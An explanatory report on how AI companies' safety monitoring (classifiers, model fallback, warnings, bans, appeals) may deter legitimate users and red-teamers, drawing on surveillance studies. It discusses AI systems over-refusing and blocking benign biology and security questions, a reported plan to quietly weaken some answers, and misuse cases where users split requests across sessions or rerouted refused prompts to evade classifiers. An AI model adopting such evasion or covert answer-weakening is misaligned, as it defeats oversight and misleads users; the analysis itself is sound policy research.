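# Chilling effects of AI safety monitoring on legitimate users and independent red-teamers

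## What a chilling effect is and how AI companies monitor use

A chilling effect occurs when people give up or scale back lawful or legitimate activity because they fear punishment or dislike being watched. The phrase comes from American free-speech law, where judges worried that a vague statute would silence people whom no court would convict. It has since spread to surveillance research, computer security and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

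Most people use the strongest AI models through an account, and the models run on computers that the company controls. This lets OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, check what users type and what the models write back, and both companies do. Software does most of the checking and employees do the rest. A user whose activity looks like misuse may get a refusal, a warning or a closed account. This safety monitoring is meant to stop people from using models for fraud, hacking or weapons. The concern is its effect on everyone else, especially people who provoke a model into harmful behaviour to study and report it.

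In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) used the term more narrowly, to mean the discouragement of important research. They blamed missing legal and technical protections, together with unclear norms. Someone who cannot tell what a company allows will probably avoid even some work that the company would never have punished.

### Blocks, deterrence and displacement

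Suppose a microbiologist asks Claude about a toxin and Claude refuses. This is a block. A week later she has another question, but she doesn't ask it because she thinks she might lose her account if she is flagged again. This is deterrence, and because the question was legitimate, it is also a chilling effect. If she instead asks another company's model, or one that runs on her own computer, this is displacement, because her work continues elsewhere.

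One of these often leads to the next, but only a block leaves a record in the company's logs. With deterrence and displacement, the company never receives the request. If virology questions to a chatbot fell by a third after a round of bans, the company could not tell from its logs whether the virologists had stopped asking or gone elsewhere.

*Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (Cornelißen, 2026) relays a report by the news site 404 Media that some security consultants have switched to open models such as GLM, which they can run without a company's classifiers (models that label a prompt or answer as acceptable or suspect). The switch hurts Anthropic or OpenAI, and perhaps the consultants if the open model is weaker, but the security work continues.

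It is harder to spot researchers watering down their tests than stopping them. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who might choose milder prompt attacks over more dangerous ones, or test text where images would be more revealing, because they don't know how the company will react. OpenAI recommends a version of this when its systems withhold an answer to a security question. It suggests that the user try again with a defensive aim and leave out unnecessary exploit details. A network administrator can easily follow that advice, but someone researching the exploit itself needs those details.

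Monitoring is meant to deter some people. If a fraudster avoids ChatGPT because OpenAI might notice, monitoring has worked, and this should not count as a chilling effect. But the same rules and warnings reach researchers too, so a company cannot easily deter fraudsters without also deterring researchers.

### Who stands to lose what

Ordinary users encounter the monitoring system least, and OpenAI tells them that discussing a sensitive topic does not by itself lead to permanent account closure. But Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that until August 2026 the biology classifier on Claude Fable 5, one of the company's most capable models, flagged some questions about lab results and symptoms.

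Professionals in security and biology meet it constantly, because the classifiers screen for their normal vocabulary. In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Anthropic warns security users to expect high rates of intervention and advises against using the model for professional biology research. Both companies offer such people verified access, which loosens safeguards for users who prove their identity or professional purpose, though approval is not automatic.

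Independent red-teamers probe a released model for harmful behaviour without an invitation from the company. They try to bypass its safeguards, and OpenAI lists such attempts among its reasons for warning a user. A classifier that flags a nurse's question about an overdose has made a false positive, a mistake about a legitimate request, but one that flags a red-teamer's attempt to bypass safeguards has labelled the act correctly. The red-teamer differs from a malicious user only in purpose, which the classifier can't detect. Longpre and colleagues therefore rely on the idea of good-faith research, adapted from the US Department of Justice, meaning testing that is designed to avoid harm and used mainly to improve safety.

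Their evidence that such people hold back comes from informal discussions among themselves and colleagues. These people do the work and want better protection for it, so their account is good evidence of how the fear operates but not of how common it is.

### The monitoring chain

Monitoring begins with an automated flag. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. The company looks at patterns as well as single messages, since a harmless line may look worse as part of a long conversation. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its stronger models, and they cover everything the model reads. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that this includes files, search results and stored memory,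 so a user can trigger a flag with text that someone else wrote. Users learn of a flag only if it leads to further action.

The first consequence of a flagged request is usually a refusal or an answer from a weaker model. When a biology classifier fires on Fable 5, Anthropic's system sends the question to Opus 5. Offensive security questions go to the older Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a company plan to weaken some Fable 5 answers on AI development without telling the user, which would have departed from this practice. Anthropic blocks some requests outright, such as attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning.

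Programmers who connect their own software to Claude through the API must set up the switch themselves. This matters to testers because an answer from Opus 4.8 is little evidence of how Fable 5 behaves. The UK AI Security Institute's testing software records which model produced each answer, according to *Fallbacks*, part of the software's manual.

A switch is a minor event. Cornelißen quotes Anthropic's documentation for its coding tool, which calls it "expected routing for these domains, not an account flag." Repeated flags can have larger consequences. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes temporarily making filters more sensitive for users who repeatedly break its policies. For its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI may run extra checks on every request from an account with many recent flags, even requests unrelated to security or biology. The user sees a message about additional safety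 checks and waits longer. OpenAI stresses that the message is not a finding of wrongdoing, but more activity of the kind that was flagged can extend the period of extra checks, and marking a response as a mistake doesn't end it immediately. A security tester who sees this message after asking about holiday flights can tell that the account is under suspicion, not the question.

**Human review.** At OpenAI, trained staff with limited access to the user's information look at flagged activity in context, then dismiss it, act on it or pass it up for closer study. Reviewers can read the surrounding conversation, so this is the first stage at which the user's purpose could count. Users can't see the review, and OpenAI's description doesn't mention telling them when one begins or when it clears them. A user may therefore keep worrying for months after a reviewer has quickly cleared them.

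A warning is the first step in which the company addresses the user as a possible offender. OpenAI emails the warning with a link for appeals and may close the account if violations continue. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that the company bases warnings for API customers on violations across the entire account, so a business may get one because of a few of its own customers.

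OpenAI's descriptions of when it suspends or closes accounts don't fully agree. According to *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, bans are for egregious behaviour in a very limited set of circumstances. According to the community safety post, OpenAI has zero tolerance for help with violence and aims to revoke access at once, including to any other accounts the same person has. Both may be true of different offences, but they give readers little idea of how likely a ban is. For security work through the API, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a temporary loss of access to certain models, with a seven-day period, and acknowledges that legitimate research may trigger it. If an organisation does not give each of its end users a separate identifier, one person's activity can cut off all of them.

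Users generally find out about a suspension, if only because they can't access their accounts, but they are less likely to learn the reason. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says only that the company "may notify" them of its reasons.

Both companies accept appeals. The best figures come from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Between January and June 2026, the company banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. In the same months of 2025, it banned 690,000 accounts, received 35,000 appeals and overturned about 1,000 bans (Anthropic, *System Trust and Reporting*, 2025). The share of appeals that succeeded therefore rose from roughly 3% to 11%.

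Neither number is the rate of wrongful bans. The 2026 total includes accounts that broke the terms of service or came from countries where Anthropic offers no service. Many of those may be throwaway accounts whose owners would never appeal, though legitimate users may not appeal either. Still, by the company's own count, wrongful bans run to tens of thousands in half a year. A rejected appeal can come with as little explanation as the ban itself. In the forum post *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter for security jobs says they lost a ChatGPT account after pasting in the résumés of candidates for offensive-security jobs, then got a form reply to their appeal.

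**The police.** The last step is rare. After a deeper investigation, OpenAI reports a user to law enforcement if the chats point to a credible threat that somebody else will soon be hurt. Its description provides for no notice to the user. (Government demands for data are a separate channel: OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 146 requests for content in the first half of 2026.)

AI companies are under pressure to refer more users to the police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned the suspect in a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, eight months before the attack without telling the police. Canadian police allege that the suspect killed eight people. OpenAI has described more flexible criteria for referral, because a user may never spell out the target, means and timing of an attack. This flexibility seems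 reasonable after Tumbler Ridge, but it also makes it slightly harder for a crime novelist to know what might lead to a referral.

### The companies' case

The argument for enforcement rests on cases like that of a cell in northern Yemen, which used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Classifiers blocked many of the cell's requests but not all, partly because its members split the work over many sessions so that no single one revealed the aim. They test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to ask what had gone wrong. Anthropic's investigators found the activity and banned the accounts. Checks on single requests could not have done that alone, which is the best reason for monitoring accounts. However, the cell had already built a simulation kit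 that works without Claude, so the bans took away only one of its tools.

In a second case from the same report, a classifier blocked a request in May 2026 for help with a grant application. The proposed research, at a military research institute, would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Although the classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the application, Anthropic investigated further and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists from regions where Anthropic offers no service. It banned the accounts and informed the authorities. The operator was back within days and then rebuilt the platform so that prompts Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists meant harm, and similar research could help with vaccines. The monitoring pushed some of the platform's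 use onto other models, and whether it also disrupted a weapons risk for a few days depends on what the scientists intended.

Anthropic concludes that no classifier can reliably identify intent in fields like this, so it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but reasoned that misuse could be catastrophic and that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related switches by about 85% in its tests. It still deliberately blocks some questions that are very likely benign, as a safety margin.

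This argument is reasonable as far as it goes. If one missed request could contribute to a pandemic, preventing that justifies annoying thousands of biologists. OpenAI has also worried about refusing too much. Its executives reportedly told staff that models shouldn't refuse too often, for fear of blocking health researchers, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. Neither company can account for the questions that users never asked. Anthropic could measure the 85% because switches appear in its logs.

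### Why most flagged users can be innocent

Monitoring also falls on legitimate users because they far outnumber misusers. In a hypothetical service with 1,000,000 accounts, 1,000 belong to misusers, and a classifier catches 95% of misusers and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. It would flag 950 misusers and 4,995 legitimate users.

- It flags 950 of the 1,000 misusers.
- It flags 0.5% of the other 999,000 accounts, which is 4,995.
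- Of the 5,945 flagged accounts, 4,995 are innocent, or 84%.

This classifier works well, but misusers are so rare that even a tiny error rate among honest users produces more false flags than correct ones. Human review is meant to correct this, and it can help a lot. If reviewers upheld every correct flag and cleared nine in ten of the innocent accounts, about 500 innocent people would still face a sanction, roughly a third of everyone sanctioned.

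An innocent account holder in this example has a 1 in 200 chance of being flagged on average, but the risk can be much higher for some groups. Suppose that 4,000 of the 4,995 innocent people flagged belong to a group of 20,000 security and biology professionals. A professional's chance of being flagged is then 1 in 5, while everybody else's is about 1 in 1,000. A company could accurately publish the overall rate and still badly mislead the professionals about their own risk.

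### When a legitimate user stops

Whether a flag, or the thought of one, changes what somebody does depends on what they stand to gain and lose. A simple rule captures most of it. A person tests a model, or reports a flaw in it, when

B > p × C + h

where B is the benefit to that person, p the chance of a sanction as they perceive it, C the cost of that sanction and h the hassle of going ahead (forms, delays, identity checks). The dislike of being watched can go into h too, since it is there even when p is zero.

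Suppose the benefit is $300 and losing the account would cost $5,000. At a perceived risk of 2%, the expected cost is $100, and the person proceeds. At 10%, it is $500, and the person stops. The tipping point is 6% without hassle, or 5% with $50 of hassle. The perceived risk might have risen while the true risk stayed at 1%, perhaps because the person read that OpenAI was suspending people for reverse engineering with Codex, its coding agent.

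The same terms distinguish a block from deterrence. A block removes the benefit, whatever the risk of a sanction, because the user gets no answer. Under deterrence, the user can still get an answer but is discouraged from asking by p, C and h. Displacement happens when the user is better off with another model once all these terms are counted, even if its answers are worse.

The rule also suggests changes a company could make without loosening its classifiers. Telling users plainly what a notice means should bring p closer to the true risk, and quick appeals lower C. By the same rule, red-teamers may be especially easy to deter. Their C is high because a researcher who loses an account over one experiment loses it for every other project too, as Longpre and colleagues stress. Their B is often low because most of the benefit of fixing a flaw goes to the company's other users. An unpaid tester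 who values a report at $50 and faces the same $5,000 loss stops once the perceived risk passes 1%.

People don't really calculate like this. Many will refuse a small chance of a large loss even when the expected benefit is larger, and someone whose thesis depends on one account might stop at a risk far below the tipping point.

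## Wikipedia reading, web searches and tweets after surveillance became news

Researchers look for chilling effects by comparing how often people did something before and after learning of a risk, because they can't count the questions that people decided not to ask. Two events gave them a good chance to do this. In June 2013 newspapers published documents about mass surveillance of the internet, leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). In June 2020 China imposed a security law on Hong Kong under which people could go to prison for what they posted. Studies of such events are natural experiments, and their main weakness is that other things changed at the same time.

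### Wikipedia

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, asked whether people read less about terrorism on the English Wikipedia after 6 June 2013, when the first stories about PRISM, an NSA surveillance program, appeared. He took his topics from a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security gives to analysts who monitor social media. Forty-eight of its terrorism keywords had a usable article. Some are alarming, such as "dirty bomb" and "car bomb", but others are just country names, such as Nigeria and Iraq. Penney used the list so that he wouldn't be choosing the topics himself, and he didn't assume that readers knew of it.

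He also asked 415 internet users to rate the subjects from 1 to 5. They thought reading about the subjects was unlikely to cause trouble with the government (1.95 on average). Their average was 2.62, still below the middle of the scale, when asked whether they would avoid the subjects if they knew the government was monitoring people online.

Average monthly views of the 48 articles fell from 2.78 million before June 2013 to 2.25 million afterwards, a drop of 19%. Such a comparison can mislead if views were already rising or falling, so Penney used an interrupted time series. This method fits one line to the months before an event and another to the months after it, then checks whether the line jumps or changes slope:

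views = b0 + b1 × month + b2 × after + b3 × months since the event

Here "after" is 0 before June 2013 and 1 from then on. The term b0 is the starting level, b1 is the monthly growth before the event, b2 is the sudden jump, and b3 is the change in monthly growth. Penney's data ran for 32 months, from January 2012 to August 2014. Without the article on Hamas, b0 was 2.29 million views and b1 was 41,421, so the line had climbed to about 2.99 million by May 2013. The jump, b2, was a drop of 693,617 views, or 24% of the actual total for May 2013. The change in growth, b3, was −67,513, which turned the monthly growth into a monthly fall of 26,092.

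Penney's case for a lasting effect depends on leaving out the Hamas article. That article normally had about 72,000 views a month, but it had 928,533 in November 2012 and 1.22 million in July 2014, when Israel and Hamas were at war. With the article included, the sudden drop is larger, at over 30%, but the slope doesn't change significantly.

He then ran the same analysis on articles that few people would be afraid to read and compared the results with those for the 30 terrorism articles his raters found most sensitive.

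| Articles | Sudden change in June 2013 | Significant change in trend |
|---|---|---|
| 30 most sensitive on terrorism | −26% | Yes, from growth to decline |
| 23 on domestic security | −19% | No |
| 34 on infrastructure | −2% | No |
| 26 most popular | about −7% | No |
| All of English Wikipedia | −15% | No |

Traffic to the terrorism articles fell the most. The gap is 24 percentage points against infrastructure articles, 11 against Wikipedia as a whole and 7 against domestic-security articles. Penney describes the domestic-security drop as statistically insignificant. His appendix gives it a p-value of 0.01, but the drop shrinks to 7% and loses its significance once he corrects for the tendency of each month's traffic to resemble the previous month's.

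Penney did not report a separate result for the 17 articles outside the sensitive group of 30, but it can be calculated by subtracting the figures for the 30 from those for all 47. Views of the 17, mostly on mild subjects such as Nigeria, Iraq and pirates, fell by a little over 22%, compared with 26% for the sensitive articles. If fear of the NSA was driving readers away, one would expect a much wider gap between the two groups.

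### The dispute in court

The study became evidence in a lawsuit against the NSA by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. In *Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, Penney (2018), an unpaid expert for Wikimedia, argued that awareness of the surveillance was "highly likely" to have had a large-scale chilling effect on the site's users. In *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, Salzberg (2019), a statistician brought in by the Justice Department, criticized almost every part of the analysis.

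Salzberg's best point is that views of the terrorism articles peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, before Snowden's disclosures became public. Salzberg suggests the Boston Marathon bombing that April as one possible reason for the peak. If so, reading about terrorism would have declined as the news faded. A spike near the end of the period before June also tilts that period's fitted line upwards, which makes the June drop look larger than it was.

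The bombing can't easily explain the whole difference, though. Even a million extra views in April would have raised the average for the 17 earlier months by only about 60,000, and the gap between the two averages was 527,000.

The seasons could explain more of the drop. Many schools and universities close in June, and the period from June 2013 to August 2014 contains two summers, while the earlier period contains one. Penney's model has no term for the time of year, which Salzberg also criticises. The 15% dip across English Wikipedia looks like the result of a summer lull, so the drop beyond that 15% is a better guide to any chilling effect than the full 24% or 26%.

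Salzberg and Penney also disagreed about whether to add the articles together. Salzberg charted all 48 separately and saw no common peak in May followed by a steep fall. According to Salzberg's account of the exchange, Penney replied that his question was about readers as a whole, that single articles add noise and that judging graphs by eye can mislead. Salzberg ran Penney's model on the separate articles and got exactly the same estimated drop, but with weaker statistical significance and in some cases none. The articles followed systematically different paths, which adding them up had hidden, so the estimate is much less certain than it first appeared.

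The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) points out that Penney's figures count only desktop views, from a period when people were moving to mobile devices. That gradual shift can't explain the sudden drop in June, but it could explain the slow decline afterwards. Penney counted views for the comparison groups the same way, which partly controls for the shift, unless readers of terrorism articles switched to phones faster than others.

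A press article reposted by Strategic Study India (2016) raises another possible explanation, that the Snowden story temporarily distracted readers from other subjects, including terrorism. If so, reading about terrorism should have recovered as the story grew old, but Penney's data show no such recovery by August 2014.

Salzberg has better evidence than Penney on how long the effect lasted. Penney wrote of a long-term and possibly permanent chill, although he acknowledged that his data could not settle the matter. Salzberg followed the articles to 2018 and found views at about their 2012 to 2014 levels, even after correcting for mobile readers. Views might have been even higher without the leaks. But if Penney's earlier trend had continued, the articles would have had about 3.6 million views in August 2014, nearly twice the 1.9 million on his new trend line, and few people would believe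 that news about the NSA had halved their readership.

An extra drop in views probably did occur in June 2013. It may have been a tenth or less, and there is little reason to think it was permanent.

### Google searches

Searches for sensitive terms also fell after the leaks, though by less. Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, used Google's public data on 282 search terms in eleven countries. Independent raters scored each term for sensitivity, separating searches that might cause trouble with the government from those that would be embarrassing if a friend found out. Many of the terms came from the Homeland Security list that Penney later used.

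This is a better test of fear than a single group of articles, because fear should reduce some searches and not others. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) reports that searches that might interest the government declined in the United States while overall search volume kept growing. The blog called the change small but definite, and said it was a "wild exaggeration" to claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words.

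The estimated fall in searches has shrunk over time. One draft put it at roughly 10% for the terms most likely to cause trouble with the government. The 2015 version that Penney cites gives 5% for privacy-sensitive terms, and the chapter published in 2017 gives 4%, according to his court declaration. The figures may not cover exactly the same terms, but a fall of about 4% to 5% seems the fairest summary.

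Accounts differ on which searches declined in which countries. StatsChat found that government-related searches declined only in the United States, while the article reposted by Strategic Study India describes people both there and abroad avoiding terms such as "dirty bomb" and "pandemic". Priceonomics reports that Americans kept searching for personally sensitive terms such as "escorts" and "gender reassignment", but users in other countries searched for them less.

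The American pattern is open to the same objection as the Wikipedia study. If interest in terrorism was fading after the Boston bombing, searches related to terrorism would fall and searches for escorts would not. Fear of exposure fits the decline abroad better than fading interest does, because the bombing gave nobody a reason to search more for escorts in April and less in June.

In a letter that Wittes posted as *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (2014), Tucker listed reasons why the leaks might have changed nothing, including the possibility that most people had little interest in them. It is therefore notable that searches changed at all. But Google reports searches as an index from 0 to 100, not as a count, so the data don't show how many searches were lost. They also don't distinguish people who stopped searching for "dirty bomb" from people who searched for it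 on another search engine. Marthews and Tucker suggested that foreign users might turn to search engines outside the United States.

Their data stopped in mid-December 2013, only about six months after the leaks. Sören Preibusch studied Bing searches and the use of Tor, a browser that hides its user's identity. As Penney recounts, he found that people's behaviour changed at once but that the changes "faded quickly". Preibusch was partly counting steps people took to protect themselves. Those steps take effort to keep up, while avoiding a subject does not, so the two kinds of behaviour might fade at different speeds.

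### Hong Kong

In the Snowden case, people learned that someone might be watching, but the law on what they could read stayed the same. Hong Kong's National Security Law, which took effect on 30 June 2020, created broadly defined offences of secession, subversion, terrorist activity and collusion with foreign countries. Police arrested at least 100 people under it in the first six months, and at least 24 of the arrests involved charges over speech.

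Wang and Mayer (2022), in *Self-Censorship Under Law*, looked for two reactions on Twitter: deleting old posts and not writing new ones. Researchers normally can't see deleted tweets, but other people had archived samples of Twitter's public stream in 2019. Wang and Mayer identified users in these samples who gave Hong Kong as their location, then checked whether their archived tweets and accounts were still available. They did the same for users in three other cities and for a random sample of users who had listed a location.

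| Users | Tweets deleted from accounts still public | Tweets no longer accessible for any reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 34.1% | 55.8% |
| Taipei | 33.9% | 47.5% |
| New York | 28.6% | 45.1% |
| Tokyo | 27.9% | 45.9% |
| Random sample | 15.0% | 45.7% |

Hong Kong users were over twice as likely as the random sample to delete a tweet. The difference between Hong Kong and New York is much smaller, and there is almost none between Hong Kong and Taipei. Wang and Mayer suggest that Taiwanese users were afraid too, because the law also covers offences committed abroad by non-residents and many people in Taiwan travel to China. That is plausible, but so is a shared habit of deleting old posts. The right-hand column is stronger evidence because it includes accounts that users closed or made private, and Hong Kong's figure there differs from every other group's by at least eight points.

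Two further details weaken the deletion result. The check shows that a 2019 tweet was gone, but not when it was removed, so a tweet deleted in February 2020, before the law, counts as an effect of the law. Also, about 36% of Hong Kong tweets with politically sensitive keywords had become inaccessible, close to the 34% deletion rate for tweets in general. Fear could still explain the similar rates if people deleted their entire history, but people who are tired of Twitter do that too.

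Wang and Mayer looked for signs of self-censorship in 7 million tweets that 1,500 Hong Kong users posted between January 2019 and mid-2022. They measured the share containing sensitive keywords, drawn mainly from terms that chat apps in mainland China censor. Human reviewers checked 100 tweets that this method labelled political and judged that seven were not about Hong Kong's geopolitics.

The share of sensitive tweets peaked around August 2019, during mass protests against a proposed extradition law, and fell as the protests subsided. It rose again in the summer of 2020, dropped rapidly after July and kept falling until the data ended about two years later. Tweets about games, music, food and travel held steady, so a general loss of interest in Twitter is an unlikely explanation. In a matching sample of users from elsewhere, the share of sensitive tweets sometimes returned to earlier levels,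 for example when Russia invaded Ukraine in early 2022, but in Hong Kong it never did.

As Wang and Mayer acknowledge, the main rival explanation is that the protests had raised political talk to an unusual level in 2019, so some decline was bound to follow. But the protests don't explain the second fall, right after the law took effect, or the two years without a recovery. A keyword search would also make people look silent if they had replaced a dangerous word with a nickname or a joke, or moved to a private messaging app.

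Wang and Mayer downloaded these tweets in August 2022, after users had already deleted many of their older ones. If sensitive tweets from before the law were missing, the true decline was steeper than the measured one. The fall in new political posts is the most convincing result in the three studies, and it lasted longest.

### From governments to AI companies

*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) offers a mathematical model that helps compare these cases with a company's monitoring. In the model, an authority, which may be a government, a company or a platform, chooses how closely it watches, how much it tolerates and how severely it punishes. The Snowden leaks raised only people's sense of how closely they were watched. Hong Kong's law lowered tolerance and made punishment more severe. An AI company can watch more closely with a new classifier,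 tolerate less with a stricter usage policy and punish more severely with a wave of bans.

The model also predicts that when punishment grows with the offence and the authority misses some offences, people with modest desires do as they like because the risk is small. Those who want to go furthest still act, but hold back somewhat. AI companies mostly scale punishment to the offence, so the model implies that a red-teamer would tone down the most aggressive tests before giving up testing altogether. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who may be doing this. The match is only suggestive, because Daymude and colleagues illustrate the model with real cases and did not fit it to data.

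The Wikipedia and Google results suggest that monitoring can deter people even when punishment is very unlikely. Penney knew of no evidence that anyone had been prosecuted for reading Wikipedia, and his raters did not expect to get in trouble. In the rule B > p × C + h, most of the effect must then have come from h, the dislike of being watched. If so, an AI company can't remove the chilling effect just by keeping bans rare.

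The size of the effect doesn't transfer to AI monitoring, however. A curious reader loses almost nothing by skipping an encyclopedia article, so a little unease is enough to deter them. A researcher whose thesis depends on testing a model has far more reason to continue. But the researcher also runs a real risk, since trying to bypass a model's safeguards can bring a warning from OpenAI, whereas reading about car bombs breaks no Wikipedia rule. The first difference would make the effect on researchers smaller and the second would make it larger, and the three studies don't show which is stronger.

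Prison is worse than a lost account, so Hong Kong is a poor guide to how many testers would stop, but it may be a better guide to how long they would stay away. The Snowden leaks were a single shock with no visible punishment, and views of the Wikipedia articles showed no lasting decline. In Hong Kong, the arrests continued and people stayed silent. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but AI users also get regular reminders through refusals, notices and reports of bans.

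People can avoid a company's monitoring much more easily than a state's. A reader who fears the NSA gains little by moving to another American website, but a tester who fears Anthropic can run an open model at home. If sensitive requests to Claude fell, more of the decline would therefore come from people moving to other models than it would under state surveillance, and a company that counted the whole decline as lost research would overstate the harm.

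Independent red-teamers are also too few for a drop in their activity to show up in totals like those Penney used. Suppose they send one in every 10,000 requests to a chatbot. If half of those requests stopped overnight, traffic would fall by 0.005%, far less than it varies between a Tuesday and a Sunday. A company could run an interrupted time series analysis on red-teamers' requests in its own logs, but it would first have to identify their accounts.

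## Experiments and surveys in which people are told they are watched

News of the NSA's surveillance reached everybody at once, so researchers couldn't compare people who knew about it with similar people who didn't. Experimenters can make such a comparison by randomly choosing who is reminded of surveillance. But participants usually only say what they would do, and nobody checks whether they do it.

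### A reminder of surveillance

*Under Surveillance* (Stoycheff, 2016) reports an experiment with 255 people. Stoycheff reminded some of them, chosen at random, that the government monitors online activity. Everyone then saw an invented Facebook post about US airstrikes on Islamic State in Iraq. Stoycheff asked how they thought other Americans felt about the strikes and whether they would voice their own opinion online.

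The experiment built on the spiral of silence, the theory that people who believe the majority disagrees with them are less likely to state their political views in public (Wayne State University, *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media*). The reminder strengthened this tendency, most of all among people who thought the surveillance was justified. Opponents of surveillance who got the reminder were about equally reluctant to speak whether or not the people around them agreed with them.

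If the experiment's result carries over to AI, even a safety researcher who approves of Anthropic's monitoring could hold back, perhaps more than a colleague who resents it. It may well not carry over, because the experiment measured how willing people said they were to comment on one political post in front of friends and strangers. Someone who types a prompt into Claude has no such audience, only a classifier and perhaps a reviewer.

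### A law, a watcher and a personal threat

Penney (2017), in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, compared different kinds of threat. In March 2014 he surveyed 1,212 people from a crowdsourcing site whose users roughly resemble American internet users. He asked them to imagine that the government had passed a vague law against online harassment, with severe penalties, or that they had received a notice threatening legal action over something they had posted. He also asked about monitoring by the government, monitoring by an internet company, and a friend's Facebook post about getting a legal notice for illegal downloading.

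The table gives the share of respondents who said they would react in each way. A dash means that Penney reports no figure.

| Imagined situation | Less likely to speak or write on certain topics | Less likely to share their own work | More careful in what they say | More careful in what they search for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal legal notice | 75% | 72% | 81% | 59% |
| Government surveillance | 62% | 60% | 78% | 78% |
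| Vague law | 39% | 34% | 69% | – |
| Friend's legal notice | – | – | 76% | 77% |
| Company surveillance | – | – | 61% | 65% |

The 59% figure is uncertain because Penney gives 77% for the same question in his discussion. The lower figure is probably right, since it matches his breakdown of 30% who strongly agreed and 29% who somewhat agreed.

At an AI company, a usage policy roughly corresponds to the law, classifiers to the surveillance, and an emailed warning to the personal notice. Penney argues that people react strongly to the notice because it shows that someone has already singled them out, which makes punishment seem more likely. An account warning does the same, so it is probably the monitoring step short of a ban that is most likely to change what the recipient does next.

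The search column complicates this, because a prompt to a chatbot is more like a search than a public post, and if the 59% is right, the personal notice affected searches less than company surveillance did. But the notice in the survey was about something the respondent had posted, so it makes sense that it mainly discouraged posting, whereas a chatbot warning is about the user's prompts.

The situations also differ in ways other than how personal they are. Most people have no plans to harass anyone, and 47% said the harassment law would have no effect on what they wrote. The notice threatened legal action, while an AI company's warning threatens the loss of an account. These differences must explain some of the gap between 39% and 75%.

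Few users ever get a warning, but warnings may also affect people who only hear about them. 76% of respondents said that a friend's post about a legal notice would make them more careful in what they say, almost as many as said this about receiving a notice themselves. A suspended researcher who posts about the suspension on a forum could therefore deter far more people than the suspension alone. The effect may be weaker there than among friends, and some readers may decide that the researcher deserved it.

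Penney also asked what people would do if they believed the notice was mistaken. 34% said they would challenge it, 36% said they wouldn't and 30% didn't know. Of those who wouldn't or weren't sure, 81% gave the cost of a legal challenge as a reason, which hardly applies to an appeal form. But 66% mentioned the time it would take and 53% wanted to avoid trouble, and a user whose account was wrongly closed may feel the same. At Anthropic, appeals in the first half of 2026 came to about 3.5% of bans, far below 34%, though throwaway accounts probably lower the appeal rate.

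Some groups reacted more than others, but the differences were small. Penney measured them with gamma, which runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no association. Women were more likely than men to say that a personal notice would stop them from speaking (0.19), but government surveillance affected men and women alike. Younger people reacted slightly more to the law and to government surveillance. People who had followed the news about the NSA were more cautious about both government and company monitoring, so news about one kind of monitoring may affect how people behave under another.

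The strongest association was between knowing internet law and being willing to challenge a mistaken notice (0.34). If the same is true of usage policies, experienced red-teamers will appeal more often than students trying their first tests, and a company that counted its mistakes by successful appeals would miss more of those affecting students.

### Two weeks of recorded browsing

The clearest contrary evidence comes from records of people's actual behaviour. In *How we browse*, Lut, Wang and colleagues (2021) paid 31 people, mostly Georgia Institute of Technology students, $200 each to install a browser extension for 14 days. The extension logged the websites they visited, their clicks and when they typed. The participants knew this because they had signed a consent form and come to the lab to install it.

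Lut and colleagues couldn't secretly record a comparison group, so they compared participants' browsing in the first week with the second. They reasoned that people would feel most watched just after giving consent and then gradually forget, so if being watched changes behaviour, browsing should have shifted between the two weeks. They found no significant change in how much people browsed or in the kinds of sites they visited.

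Lut and colleagues suggest that observation may have had no effect, or that participants may have stayed aware of it for the full two weeks and been equally cautious in both. The results are consistent with either explanation. Any effect would also probably be small in this group. People who strongly dislike being watched would probably not have signed up, participants could switch off the extension before visiting an embarrassing site, and they faced no consequences for anything they did.

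The study had only 31 participants, so it could also have missed a modest change. Among Penney's respondents, 61% said that company surveillance would make them more careful in what they say. The browsing result is still a reason not to take that figure as a forecast.

Other studies have found that people change their behavior when they know others can see it. *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI* (Saha, 2025) describes a study in which some social media users posted less, expressed fewer emotions and tried to use more "appropriate" language once they knew researchers were monitoring them. The essay gives no numbers. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026), a paper about people who share a chatbot account, cites research finding that programmers on GitHub, a site for publishing code, write more careful notes about their changes because they know others can read them.

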